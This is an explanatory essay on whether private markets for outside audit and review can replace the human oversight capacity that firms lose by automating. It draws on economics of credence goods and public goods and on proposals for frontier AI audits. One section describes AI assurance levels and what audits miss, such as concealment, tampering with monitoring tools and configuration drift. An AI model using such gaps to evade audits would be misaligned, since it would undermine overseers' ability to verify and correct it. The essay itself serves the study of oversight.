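# Can a private market for outside audit and review supply the oversight that automating firms give up?

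## The claim that oversight can be bought, and the five premises it rests on

A market for oversight exists wherever organisations pay outside specialists to check their work or the work of their machines. Public companies buy audits of their accounts, manufacturers send products to testing laboratories, and software companies pay security firms to try to break into their systems. Automation makes this market more important, because a firm that hands work to AI systems may stop employing the people who could tell whether the work was right.

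Some scholars argue that skill in checking work is a resource that firms share, and that each firm runs it down a little by automating. One reply is that a firm without checkers can hire them, much as it hires lawyers, and that specialists will appear to meet the demand. This reply, the market claim, holds that private firms will sell enough oversight to all who need it, so no shared resource runs down. The claim rests on five premises, which can fail separately.

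### A firm that gives up its checkers

The decision can look sensible from inside the firm. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes a hypothetical organisation that uses AI to help maintain an important software service. Its staff still review changes to the code, but an automated analysis service does much of the detailed checking. The tool works well, so reviews go faster, people less often have to work out unaided what is wrong with a change, and keeping every reviewer in practice starts to seem less urgent.

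In an extension of the original case, the firm stops replacing reviewers who leave and moves the rest to other work. Its contingency plan is to call in an outside code-review company if the tool fails or a customer wants proof that the code is safe.

Managers can let skill decline without being careless. In Gan and Gan's model, the organisation foresees the loss of skill and accepts it, because human skill catches fewer additional errors when a good tool already catches most of them. In their numerical illustration, the organisation with the best tool detects 99.3 percent of errors while the tool is running, and the one with the worst tool detects 86.8 percent. But the organisation with the best tool keeps up no routine practice, and when the tool first fails it detects only 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75.0 percent for the organisation with the worst tool.

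Those figures follow from the model's assumptions and don't describe any real firm. The closest field evidence Gan and Gan cite comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced AI-assisted detection. The share in which the doctor found an adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so a different mix of patients or a change in effort could explain some of the drop.

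### What the firm would have to buy

The outside company in the contingency plan has to replace the firm's oversight capacity, meaning the people, skill, access and authority needed to find errors in a system's work and get them corrected. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes that "human oversight" usually refers more narrowly to people who watch over an AI system while it runs. A market can also supply review before a system goes live or after something has gone wrong.

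Even inside one organisation, the people who oversee an AI system do quite different jobs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of an employer that uses AI to assess job applicants. A hiring manager decides, applicant by applicant, whether the AI's assessment is good enough to use. A technician watches whether the system as a whole is drifting out of bounds, and a compliance officer judges whether a reported problem is a matter of fairness. It is fairly easy to imagine an outside firm doing the technician's or the compliance officer's work, but harder to imagine it doing the hiring manager's, which has to be done for every applicant.

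Skill is also only part of what a firm must buy. Even an excellent code reviewer needs access to the code to find flaws, and the authority to delay a release to stop serious flaws from shipping.

Sellers in this market offer several products that are easy to confuse. An evaluation tests what an AI system can or tends to do. For the software firm, an evaluator might plant 200 known flaws in the code and count how many the analysis tool catches. An audit is an outside check of an organisation's claims or practices against stated criteria, and it ends in a signed conclusion. If the firm tells its customers that a trained person approves every change to its payment code, an auditor can sample the records and sign a statement on whether that is true. The audit may draw on the evaluation, but it covers people and procedures as well as the tool. If this work goes well, customers get assurance, which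 is justified confidence in something they cannot check for themselves. A signed conclusion does not provide assurance to customers who have no reason to trust the auditor.

What an auditor checks matters as much as whether the auditor signs off. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, and *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two ways to check this. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the system has a stop button and that someone has warned the staff about trusting the system too much. Or researchers can observe the staff for a set time and record whether they notice bad outputs, step in when they should and override them correctly. A firm could pass the checklist even if none of its staff knew when to press the stop button.

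### Private reviews, public findings and a common pool

Economists classify goods by whether a supplier can exclude people who do not pay, and whether one person's use leaves less for others. Forms of oversight differ on these criteria, and much of the confusion about whether oversight is a private or a public matter comes from treating them all as one thing.

A single review is a private good. The code-review company works only for clients who pay, and a week it spends on one firm's code is unavailable to any other firm. Markets usually supply goods of this kind without much help.

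Suppose, though, that thousands of other firms use the same analysis tool, and the reviewer discovers that it misses a whole class of security flaw and publishes the finding. All of those firms can now act on it. Nobody can keep it from firms that paid nothing, and one firm's use of it doesn't make it less useful to the others. This makes it a public good, and public goods invite free riding, which means enjoying a benefit while leaving others to pay for it. Each firm would prefer that another firm fund the investigation. If they all wait, it never happens, even though together they would gladly have paid for it.

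An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. If the software firm saves money by skipping a review, and a flaw then exposes its customers' bank details, the customers bear a cost that the firm's review budget did not include. Externalities can also be good, as when the published finding helps people who never dealt with the reviewer.

The pool of people who can do the reviewing resembles a common-pool resource, such as a fishing ground, where it is hard to keep users out and whatever one user takes leaves less for the others. Any firm can recruit experienced code reviewers, even if it has never trained one, and a reviewer who is busy with one client is unavailable to the next.

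The comparison with a fishery is imperfect, because a boat removes the fish for good, whereas a client gives the expert back at the end of the contract, perhaps more skilled from the practice. The pool shrinks when firms keep hiring senior people but stop training juniors. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026), the fullest statement of the case that firms run down shared expertise, describes the pool as "non-rivalrous in access but collectively degradable". This departs from the textbook definition of a commons, in which one user's taking leaves less for the others, but it correctly attributes the damage to the failure to train new experts rather than to the use of existing ones.

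Experts also differ from fish in the open sea in that they have a price, their wage. If reviewers become scarce, their pay should rise, and higher pay may draw more people into training. The view that the market will maintain the pool of reviewers depends on this adjustment happening before the shortage does harm.

### Who gains and who loses when firms stop training

Lovett's argument starts from the way firms used to produce experts unintentionally. They hired juniors because they needed junior work done, and some of those juniors became experts whom any employer could later hire. Once AI does the junior work, a firm can close its entry-level posts and keep all of the savings, but the smaller supply of experts some years later hurts every organisation that needs to hire one.

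A made-up example shows why each firm goes ahead anyway. In a profession of 100 firms, closing a trainee programme saves a firm 1 million dollars but costs the profession 5 million in later shortages, spread evenly across the firms. A firm that closes its programme saves 1 million and bears only 50,000 of the resulting cost, so all 100 firms close theirs. Each firm has then saved 1 million and bears 5 million in costs, even though closing its own programme was the profitable choice.

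The argument also depends on the size of the later cost to the profession. If that cost were half a million in the example instead of 5 million, closing the programmes would leave everyone better off. We can infer from the structure of the incentives which way firms will err, if they err, but not how large the loss is.

The experts for hire today exist because organisations invested in training them 5 to 20 years ago. Lovett estimates that if firms began cutting entry-level posts in 2023, the effect on the supply of experienced people would not show until between 2030 and 2045. Reviewers could therefore be plentiful now whether or not organisations are training their replacements, which makes current availability a weak test of the market claim.

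Lovett calls depletion across a whole profession "a structural prediction", not an observed outcome. Lovett cites payroll data from Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), who found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16 percent in relative terms between October 2022 and September 2025, while employment of those aged 35 to 49 grew by over 8 percent. This is the pattern one would expect if firms were cutting the jobs in which people learn, but the data cover less than three years of employment and don't measure skill.

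Some of the evidence Lovett reviews counts against this argument. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found no effect on earnings or recorded hours among Danish workers in the first two years of generative AI. In a trial by Everett and colleagues (2025), doctors' diagnoses improved when the workflow made them engage with the AI's reasoning. Lovett accepts that the pool of checkers is still healthy in most professions, and expects less trouble in fields such as nursing, where people learn through physical practice that AI does not replace. The argument also assumes that AI systems will keep needing human oversight, since if they became fully reliable on their own, the problem would be job losses rather than a shortage of people to check them.

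Lovett describes the software firm's contingency plan almost word for word. A firm that has eliminated its entry-level posts, Lovett writes, can still hire practitioners whom others trained, or consult outside specialists who learned their trade in the old way. This is the solution in the market claim, but Lovett considers it free riding and sees no market mechanism for spreading the cost of maintaining the pool of trained practitioners among those who benefit from it.

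### The market claim at its strongest

There are good arguments for the market claim. Firms already rely on outside experts, and a specialist who sees the failures of fifty clients may learn things that an in-house reviewer never would. Sharing reviewers also reduces the number needed. If 100 firms each need a reviewer for ten days a year, about five full-time specialists could do all 1,000 days of work. Those five would also stay in practice because they check code all year, while the software firm's own staff would have fallen out of practice.

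Demand may grow as well. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI makes work cheap to do, the human capacity to verify it becomes the binding constraint on growth. They expect profits to move towards whatever stays scarce, including insuring the outcomes of AI work. An insurer that pays when software fails has a strong reason to pay for a review of the code first. They also warn of serious market failures, so the paper only partly supports the market claim.

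Put as strongly as possible, the claim needs all of the following to be true:

1. Oversight can be separated from the work itself and bought from outside.
2. Those who need oversight will pay for enough of it.
3. Hired reviewers will report truthfully.
4. New suppliers will enter the market when demand rises, and buyers can replace bad ones.
5. Buying expertise does not run down the stock of it.

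If oversight cannot be separated from the work, the software firm can buy a report but cannot use it, because someone inside still has to know what to ask for, judge whether the answer makes sense and get the code fixed. How far the two can be separated depends on which errors matter. *Secure human oversight of AI* says that organisations may train people to detect AI failures without making them experts in the task, which suggests that at least some checking skill transfers well between tasks. Lovett would say that such people can catch inconsistent or badly formatted outputs but will miss those that look right and are wrong for reasons only a practitioner would recognise.

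If buyers will not pay for enough review, the market works smoothly but stays too small. Good reviewers exist, but firms hire them only as far as doing so protects the firm, and customers or the public suffer the remaining harm. Catalini and colleagues describe a version of this in which deploying unverified AI becomes the rational private choice, because the firm keeps the gains and society carries the risk.

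*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), however, models owners who choose how much AI capacity to install and how intensively to verify it, and finds that with capacity held fixed, they "do not necessarily buy too little" verification. When all firms verify more, useful production expands and wages rise, which reduces the return each owner expected. If the firms share no common risk, a small coordinated cut in verification would even raise welfare. A common risk has the opposite effect, because verification then also makes losses less likely. In the model, moving a little money from AI capacity into verification raises welfare, even in cases where adding verification without reducing capacity would not. Whether firms underspend on verification therefore depends on what they would give up to pay for more, and can't be assumed in general.

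A failure of truthful reporting does a different kind of damage, because firms still commission reviews, reviewers still sign them, and customers take less care as a result. Review is close to what economists call a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. The software firm gave up the staff who might have noticed a lazy review, and its customers never had such staff. A false report can then be worse than none, since people who know that nobody has checked may be more careful.

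Without entry and replacement, buyers can choose only among existing reviewers. Prices rise, queues lengthen, and careless reviewers keep their clients because the clients have no alternative. Even if new reviewers enter, they may arrive late. Gan and Gan calculate that if new training takes four periods to take effect and a single organisation loses a tenth of its existing capability each period, it must start with 1.372 units of capability to avoid ever falling below 1. A promise to train people later does not cover that gap, and the same holds for a market in which new entrants still have to learn the job.

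Together, the first four premises would show that firms can buy enough sound oversight. The fifth supports a separate claim, that buying it does not deplete a shared resource. The first four cannot establish this, because every purchase could draw on experts whom somebody else trained and nobody is replacing. If the supply of experts does shrink, the market can work well for years and then worsen, as reviews become more expensive and bad reviewers become harder to replace.

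### Markets with and without a licence

The market claim concerns an unregulated market, where anyone may sell reviews and nobody has to buy one, though contracts still bind and injured people can still sue. In a licensed market, private reviewers also compete, but only those that government has approved and supervises may sell. Two well-developed proposals are easy to mistake for defences of the market claim because both give private reviewers a central role.

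In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments set the outcomes, license private regulators and require companies to buy regulatory services from one of them. They object to letting industry set the standards because private bodies would then decide questions of public values without answering to voters, which they call the "democratic deficit". Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, makes participation voluntary. An AI developer certified by a licensed private body gains protection from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models. If the government revokes the private body's licence for negligence, every developer it certified loses that protection, which gives developers a reason to avoid a reviewer known to be lax. Ball describes this as a hybrid, not a purely private arrangement.

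Neither proposal assumes that the five premises hold. Hadfield and Clark would require firms to buy review, so their scheme doesn't depend on firms wanting enough of it. Ball would attract buyers by offering a legal benefit. Both would have a public body oversee the reviewers to catch those that approve their clients without proper scrutiny. Evidence that an unregulated market fails therefore doesn't count against either scheme, and a licensed market could work well without showing that the market claim is true.

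Licensing does not, however, increase the supply of experts. It may add to the demand for them, since Hadfield and Clark say that governments would have to develop technical expertise of their own to judge the private regulators. Ball expects that at least some of the people needed to run a private reviewing body would probably come from the AI industry and might well have a financial stake in the firms under review.

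## What an outside reviewer can supply and what the buyer must keep

The first premise of the market claim is that a firm can separate oversight from the work and buy it from outside. Take an insurer whose AI system decides a million claims a year. The insurer has let nearly all its claims assessors go and plans to hire an outside reviewer to check the system's decisions. The reviewer can take over only some of what the assessors did.

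### Five tasks in overseeing an automated system

Somebody has to set the criteria for a good decision, gather evidence about how the system decides, judge what the evidence shows, stop the system if it is doing serious harm, and correct what went wrong.

Gathering evidence is the easiest task to contract out. A reviewer with access to the files can draw a sample of claims and rerun old ones through the system without having worked at the company. Judging the evidence is also fairly easy to contract out when the answer is in the file, such as whether a policy covers flood damage. It is harder when the answer depends on things the assessors knew but never wrote down, such as which garages tend to inflate their bills.

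An outside reviewer can draft the criteria, but the insurer has to choose among them. A system that refuses fewer valid claims will probably pay more fraudulent ones. The reviewer can measure that trade-off, but how much fraud to accept is a business decision for the insurer.

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, people can intervene only if they understand that action is necessary and have enough control to take it. A good report can provide the understanding, but the insurer would have to grant the control. It could do so by contract, for instance by letting the reviewer suspend automatic refusals whenever more than 1 percent of a week's sample is wrong. A fixed rule like this is simple to write, but discretion is harder to agree on, because few insurers would let an outsider halt claims on a suspicion, and few reviewers would do so if they might have to pay for a false alarm.

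A halt also leaves claimants waiting. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes handover, in which people take over when the AI fails, as one way oversight reduces harm. An insurer without assessors has nobody to hand over to. It could keep a contractor on standby, but the contractor's staff would already have to know the insurer's policies and systems, and the insurer would be paying for their time on standby.

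The insurer can buy some of the work of correcting errors. The supplier can retrain the system and the reviewer can recommend changes, but only the insurer can reopen wrongly refused claims and pay them.

### What a sample can show

Suppose the reviewer picks 200 of the million decisions at random, and that 1 decision in 1,000 is wrong, or 1,000 a year. The chance that all 200 are right is 0.999^200, or about 82 percent, so an honest and careful reviewer would usually report finding nothing wrong.

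If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer needs to sample about 3,000 decisions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error (0.999^3000 is about 0.05). A sample of 200 with no errors rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only error rates above roughly 1.5 percent. At a million decisions a year, there could still be almost 15,000 wrong ones.

Rare but serious errors are even harder to find. If the system wrongly refuses ten claims for urgent surgery in a million decisions, a sample of 3,000 has only a 3 percent chance of including one. The arithmetic also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If half the errors look like correct decisions to an outsider, the reviewer needs about 6,000 cases instead of 3,000.

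Even a large sample can't cover changes made after it was taken. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this problem configuration drift in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Even if the underlying model stays the same, the developer can change how the system behaves by altering its instructions, loosening a filter or connecting it to a new tool. They warn that an audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

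Suppose the insurer's supplier updates the system a week after the review, and the error rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The 3,000 decisions the reviewer examined were made before the update, so they can't show the increase. A reviewer who checked 200 new decisions every week would have an 87 percent chance of seeing an error in the first week after the update. Within a few weeks the pattern would be clear, since errors would turn up about twice a week instead of once every five weeks.

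Continuous checking is therefore worth paying for when a system changes often. Brundage and colleagues would also have each certificate lapse when the system changes significantly, though they acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on which changes are significant. They also want companies to warn their auditors of upcoming changes, which requires someone inside the company to notice that a change is coming and realise that it could be important.

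### Paying for diligence

Even if the insurer orders the right kind of review, that review is close to a credence good. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, and Chiu and Karni (2020) restate the argument in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*. A car owner lacks the expertise to know what repair the car needs, and the mechanic who diagnoses the problem also sells the repair, because it is cheaper for one person to do both. Mechanics then tend to prescribe more work than necessary, even when they compete for customers.

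Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, distinguish overtreatment, in which the mechanic replaces parts that were fine, from undertreatment, in which the repair doesn't fix the car, and overcharging, in which the customer pays for work the mechanic never did. Reviewers can do all three. When a client needs a sample of 3,000 files, a reviewer can sell it 10,000, examine only 200, or bill for a senior expert when a junior did the work. A car owner learns of a bad repair when the car won't start, but the insurer may never learn of a bad review, because careless and careful reviewers will often both report no errors.

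Dulleck and colleagues tested what keeps sellers honest in an experiment where 936 participants traded as sellers and customers. Only the sellers knew which quality each customer needed. Requiring sellers to provide a quality good enough to solve the customer's problem, which the researchers called liability, made a large difference. Requiring them to charge for the quality they had actually provided made little difference. Reputation also had little effect when customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before. Letting customers choose among several sellers lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient, because sellers often provided too low a quality.

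This is discouraging for the market claim, which relies heavily on competition and reputation. But customers in the experiment knew only how a seller had treated them, whereas news of a reviewer's mistakes can reach other clients. Liability also worked perfectly in the experiment, because sellers subject to it could not provide too little. In practice, an insurer would have to discover that a review was careless and then prove it in court.

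Economic theory does not settle whether competition can solve the problem. In Chiu and Karni's model, which has two suppliers with waiting lists, every equilibrium involves some fraud. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) identifies conditions under which competition eliminates fraud, including that customers are alike and can verify which service they received. An insurer can verify that a reviewer opened 3,000 files much more easily than it can verify that the reviewer thought about them.

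The buyer's knowledge seems to matter too. Chiu and Karni cite a study of the Swiss canton of Ticino in which the general population had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives. Doctors may be healthier or less keen on surgery, so this is weak evidence by itself. But they also cite a field experiment in Athens in which taxi drivers took significantly longer detours when passengers seemed not to know the best route. An insurer that has kept some experienced assessors would probably get better reviews for the same reason.

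A more detailed contract helps only up to a point. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when a government should run a service itself or hire a contractor. They assume that no contract can specify quality completely, so a contractor can cut costs in ways that lower quality without breaking the contract. Let e be the effort, in dollars, that the contractor puts into cutting costs, c(e) the money this saves and b(e) the value of the quality it destroys. Society gains c(e) − b(e) − e, but the contractor, who does not bear the loss of quality, gains c(e) − e. The contractor therefore cuts costs further than is best for society. Government employees have less incentive to do this because they need permission to change the service and receive only part of the savings.

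The insurer's contract might require the reviewer to examine 3,000 files using a listed procedure. A senior assessor who spends ten minutes on each file needs 500 hours, and a junior who spends two minutes on each needs 100. Both can fulfil the contract by completing every listed step, although the junior is likely to miss more.

Hart and colleagues think contracting out works well when the contract can specify quality precisely, as with performance requirements for weapons, or when cutting costs does little damage, as with rubbish collection. The insurer could make review more like weapons procurement by hiding 50 claims with known errors among the 3,000 files and paying the reviewer according to how many it finds. But somebody has to invent those errors, and the most useful are ones that only an experienced assessor would think of.

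Their model also favours outside reviewers in one respect, because contractors have more reason than employees to improve quality when they can charge for the improvement. A reviewer who develops a better test can sell it to every client. Competition may strengthen this incentive, but Hart and colleagues expect competition to work less well in health care than in schools, since patients often can't tell whether a hospital has withheld care to save money. An insurer without assessors is in much the same position as those patients. The model is about public services, so applying it to a private insurer is an extrapolation, though it draws on the theory of incomplete contracts, which began as a theory of which activities firms should own.

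### The intelligent customer

Nuclear operators have long had to decide how much expertise they can safely contract out. *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) is guidance that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors. A company that holds a nuclear site licence may hire contractors, but it cannot delegate its responsibility for safety to them. ONR expects it to be an "intelligent customer", able to recognise when it needs work done, specify the work and its standards, supervise it, and evaluate it before accepting it.

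The guide's example is contractors who prepare a safety case, the documented argument that a plant is safe. The licensee must be able to check that the contractors are qualified, follow an appropriate method and use the right data and assumptions. The licensee must also understand the limits of their analysis well enough to challenge it, and be able to lead the presentation of the argument to the regulator. It doesn't have to be able to do the detailed analysis itself.

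ONR says that decisions about using and managing contractors contributed directly to construction problems at the Flamanville and Olkiluoto nuclear power stations, the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. These cases show that poor control of contractors can be dangerous, but they don't show how often companies with little expertise of their own hire contractors without coming to harm.

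The people who supply this knowledge don't all have to be employees. ONR accepts "embedded" contractors, who go through the licensee's training and work under its arrangements, though it considers direct employment generally the most secure option. It never counts the company that designed the plant as part of the licensee's capability, however long the two work together. It also expects licensees to plan for losing specialists, particularly when a licensee depends on one person or a scarce skill.

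An insurer that has kept no experts fails this test because it can't define a wrong decision precisely, compare two reviewers' bids or see that 200 files are too few. It could hire an adviser to choose the reviewer, but it would have to choose the adviser with the same lack of knowledge. The insurer needs at least a few people on staff whose judgement it has good reason to trust, with enough authority to reject a review or halt the system. They should probably also keep deciding some claims themselves, since skill declines without practice in Gan and Gan's model.

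These people could be a small fraction of the old department. The first premise is therefore roughly right about most of the hours that go into oversight, but wrong about a small part that the rest depends on. That part must be larger when the stakes are higher. ONR lets licensees supervise contractors less closely when the work matters less for nuclear safety, and a company that uses AI to sort its mail could sensibly keep much less expertise than one that uses it to decide medical claims.

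### How much access buys how much assurance

The access an organisation gives a reviewer also limits what the reviewer can conclude. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
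| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a system, with some safety filters off; a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across the company | Auditors reproduced the company's own test results and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
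| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, training data and relevant internal communications | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring tools; collusion; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records of computing; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company is obeying agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

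In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year, given investment in standard methods and in protecting companies' secrets. They described AAL-3 and AAL-4 as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". They estimated, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at AAL-3 and AAL-4 several million dollars a year.

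They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors at AAL-1 take most of what the company tells them at face value, and auditors at AAL-2 still assume that it isn't actively deceiving them. Audits at these levels can catch carelessness but will probably not catch planned deception, so a favourable conclusion is not a guarantee that the company is safe, although the public tends to read audits that way.

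An accurate audit of one system can also give a wrong picture of the company. A developer may run internal models with wider permissions than its public product, and an audit of the public product would not cover them. This is one reason the higher levels require access to the whole organisation.

The more confidence people want from an audit, the less the auditor resembles an outsider. At AAL-3, the lead auditor stays for years and reviews major decisions as the company makes them, as an embedded contractor might. Brundage and colleagues insist, however, that someone other than the company pay for the work. The auditor may examine anything, but the company still has to act on the findings.

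The insurer's reviewer faces a further obstacle if the claims system runs on a model rented from a developer, because the insurer has no right to open the developer's files to the reviewer. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company like the insurer would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. Developers largely decide who may do that and on what terms.

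### What specialists see that insiders miss

Defenders of a private audit market can reply that insiders often judge their own systems poorly. Brundage and colleagues point to groupthink and to the pressure on internal safety teams to approve a release on time. They add that auditors who work with several companies can compare them, recognise patterns and spread good practice.

Experience of other clients' failures can greatly reduce the number of claims a reviewer needs to check. Suppose that all 1,000 of the insurer's wrong decisions are among 20,000 claims for accidents abroad. The error rate in that group is 5 percent, so a random sample of 59 claims from it has a 95 percent chance of including an error. A random sample from the full million would need about 3,000 claims to have the same chance. An assessor who remembers that foreign claims always caused trouble could point the reviewer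 to them, but so could a specialist who had seen another insurer's system fail in the same way.

The reply is therefore strong when it comes to finding errors, and some practical evidence supports it. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested AI systems before release and identified safety problems that the developers then addressed. Both are government bodies, so these cases support outside review more than they support a private market for it. The developers also had their own engineers, who could understand the findings and change the systems. A firm without such people would have to pay someone to fix the problems as well as find them. If it bought both services from the reviewer, it would be like the car owner at the garage, and the reviewer would later have to judge its own repairs.

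## Who pays for review when others bear the harm

A firm that could buy excellent outside review may still decide not to. The second premise of the market claim is that those who need oversight will pay for enough of it. Some organisations do pay for review when no law requires it. In the best-documented cases, the people relying on the review stand to lose money and can take their business elsewhere. Demand is much weaker when the harm falls on people who don't have that option.

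### Audits that no law required

Some American public companies bought audits before the Securities and Exchange Commission existed and audits became compulsory. Economists such as Watts and Zimmerman (1983) explain audits as a response to distrust. Managers know more about a company than its shareholders and lenders do, and could use its money for their own benefit. Investors who suspect this will pay less for the shares or charge more for a loan, so managers gain from hiring an auditor.

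Private companies in the United States provide a better test, because audits are still optional for most of them. Minnis (2010), in *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, studied a large database of their accounts, which a company called Sageworks had gathered from accountants and banks. About three-quarters of the firms had no audit. The audited firms paid interest rates 0.64 percentage points lower on average, which would save a firm with a $2 million loan $12,800 a year. *Discussion of The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* gives the difference as 0.69 points.

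Firms that choose audits may also be better managed, which could explain the cheaper credit. Minnis therefore modelled the choice of an audit and the interest rate together, using differences in state regulation that affect the market for audits but shouldn't directly affect interest rates. Comparing audited firms with similar unaudited ones gave similar results. Lenders also relied more on the figures in audited accounts when they set rates, and the profits in those accounts better predicted the next year's cash flow. This suggests that lenders valued the information itself, not just a firm's willingness to pay for an audit.

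Other studies have found smaller effects or none, and one recent study found the opposite. *Cost of debt for private firms revisited* (Ichev, Koren and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,420 small private firms between 2006 and 2022, none of which had to have an audit. Firms that chose an audit paid interest rates about 1.7 percentage points higher. Ichev and colleagues argue that some risky firms buy audits because lenders would otherwise be reluctant to deal with them, and that the lenders then charge for the risk. The study casts doubt on the idea that audits generally make credit cheaper, but it still shows firms paying for review because a lender might refuse them.

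Insurers can create the same pressure. Fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories when it began testing electrical equipment in Chicago in the 1890s. They had to pay when faulty wiring burned down a building, and they could charge more or refuse cover if nobody had tested the equipment.

Shareholders, lenders and fire insurers all lose money if they trust something they shouldn't, and all of them can refuse to deal, so they can demand better terms from a company they distrust. If a review would save a lender $20,000 in expected losses, the lender can offer a discount of up to $20,000 to a borrower who gets one. The borrower will then count the lender's loss as its own when it decides whether a review is worth the money.

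### A review worth 26 that nobody buys

Suppose instead that a payroll company uses AI to maintain its software, and an outside review of the code costs $10,000. By catching flaws early, the review would save the company an expected $6,000 in repairs and lost business. It would also save $20,000 for the people whose wages the company handles, because some of the flaws would expose their bank details.

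The review costs $10,000 and prevents $26,000 in losses, but the company declines it because only $6,000 of those losses would be its own. The other $20,000 would fall on outsiders. If the company had to bear a fraction x of outsiders' losses, the review would be worth $6,000 + $20,000x to it. That reaches $10,000 when x is 0.2, so the company buys the review only if it must bear at least 20 percent of outsiders' losses.

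Better reviewers would not change this. The company would turn down a perfectly honest reviewer who charged $10,000, even if it had twenty to choose from. Competition or better tools would help only if they brought the price down to $6,000. Even then, the company would refuse any further checking that cost more than it saved the company, however much that checking would save everyone else.

In principle, the workers could pay. If there are 5,000 of them, 80 cents each would cover the missing $4,000 and spare each an expected loss of $4. But they work for different employers, may never have heard of the payroll company, and would each prefer that the others paid. Organising them would probably cost more than the review.

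Their employers are better placed to demand a review, since they chose the payroll company and can leave it. A large employer might do so to avoid having to explain a leak to its staff. Markets therefore sometimes account for harm to outsiders, which is a real advantage. But an employer will demand too little review if a leak would hurt it much less than its staff, or if it can't tell a careful payroll company from a careless one.

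A firm's decision to decline a review is not always a market failure, either. If the leak would cost the workers only $3,000, the review would be worth 9 in total and cost 10, and the company would be right to refuse it. The second premise fails only when the harm to outsiders is large enough to justify the review and the company bears too little of that harm.

### Cheap work and expensive checking

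The model of Catalini and colleagues suggests that AI will make such cases more common. In the model, a firm gives a task to AI when this costs less than human labour, and has a person check the result only when the check costs less than the firm's verification budget, B, the most it is willing to pay for safety on that task. The cost of a check is

c = w × t / S,

where w is the expert's wage, t is the time it takes for the truth about the work to come out, and S is the expert's stock of experience. A programmer learns of some errors in milliseconds, whereas an investor may wait years to find out whether a decision was sound.

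If w is $100, t is 6 and S is 2, a check costs $300. A firm with a budget of $200 will use the AI's work unchecked. An expert with twice the experience at the same wage would lower the cost to $150, and the firm would pay for the check. But experienced people charge more, and if their pay rises faster than their efficiency, their checks cost more. The firm would also pay for the original check if its budget rose to $350. Catalini and colleagues want liability to raise firms' budgets in this way.

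More computing power makes AI work cheaper, but in the model it doesn't make human checking cheaper. So the range of tasks AI can do at a profit grows faster than the range people can afford to check. Firms also use AI for the profitable tasks that are too expensive to check, and leave that work unchecked.

Catalini and colleagues defend multiplying an expert's wage by the time it takes for an error to surface, even though nobody pays a reviewer for years of waiting. They argue that the client is also paying the expert to be answerable for the result until then. That makes sense for a reviewer who guarantees the work. A reviewer who only gives an opinion could charge much less, though the client would get less protection.

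Catalini and colleagues also treat checking as partly a public good, since other firms can use the tools and knowledge it produces. Each firm bears a fraction, ϑ, of the harm that its checking could prevent across the economy. The cost of checking rises more and more steeply with effort, v, so the firm adds effort until the cost of a little more equals ϑ times the harm that the extra effort would prevent. Firms check too little for society unless ϑ equals 1. If the cost of checking rises with the square of effort, and each unit of effort prevents the same amount of harm, a firm that bears a fifth of the harm does a fifth of the checking it should.

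This requirement is stricter than in the payroll example, where bearing 20 percent of the harm was enough. The payroll company faced a yes-or-no decision, so bearing a modest share of the harm could change it. When a firm can choose how thorough to be, bearing a modest share makes it more thorough, but still less thorough than the full harm would justify.

Unchecked work can also drive checked work out of the market. Suppose a company has a lawyer check the AI-written contracts it sells. Each contract costs $2 to generate and $10 to check. Clients would pay $15 for a checked contract, but if they can't tell it from an unchecked one, they will pay the same price for both. As competitors who skip the lawyer push the price towards $2, the company has to stop checking or close. Economists call this a lemons market, after the used-car trade, where buyers who can't recognise a bad car won't pay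 full price for a good one.

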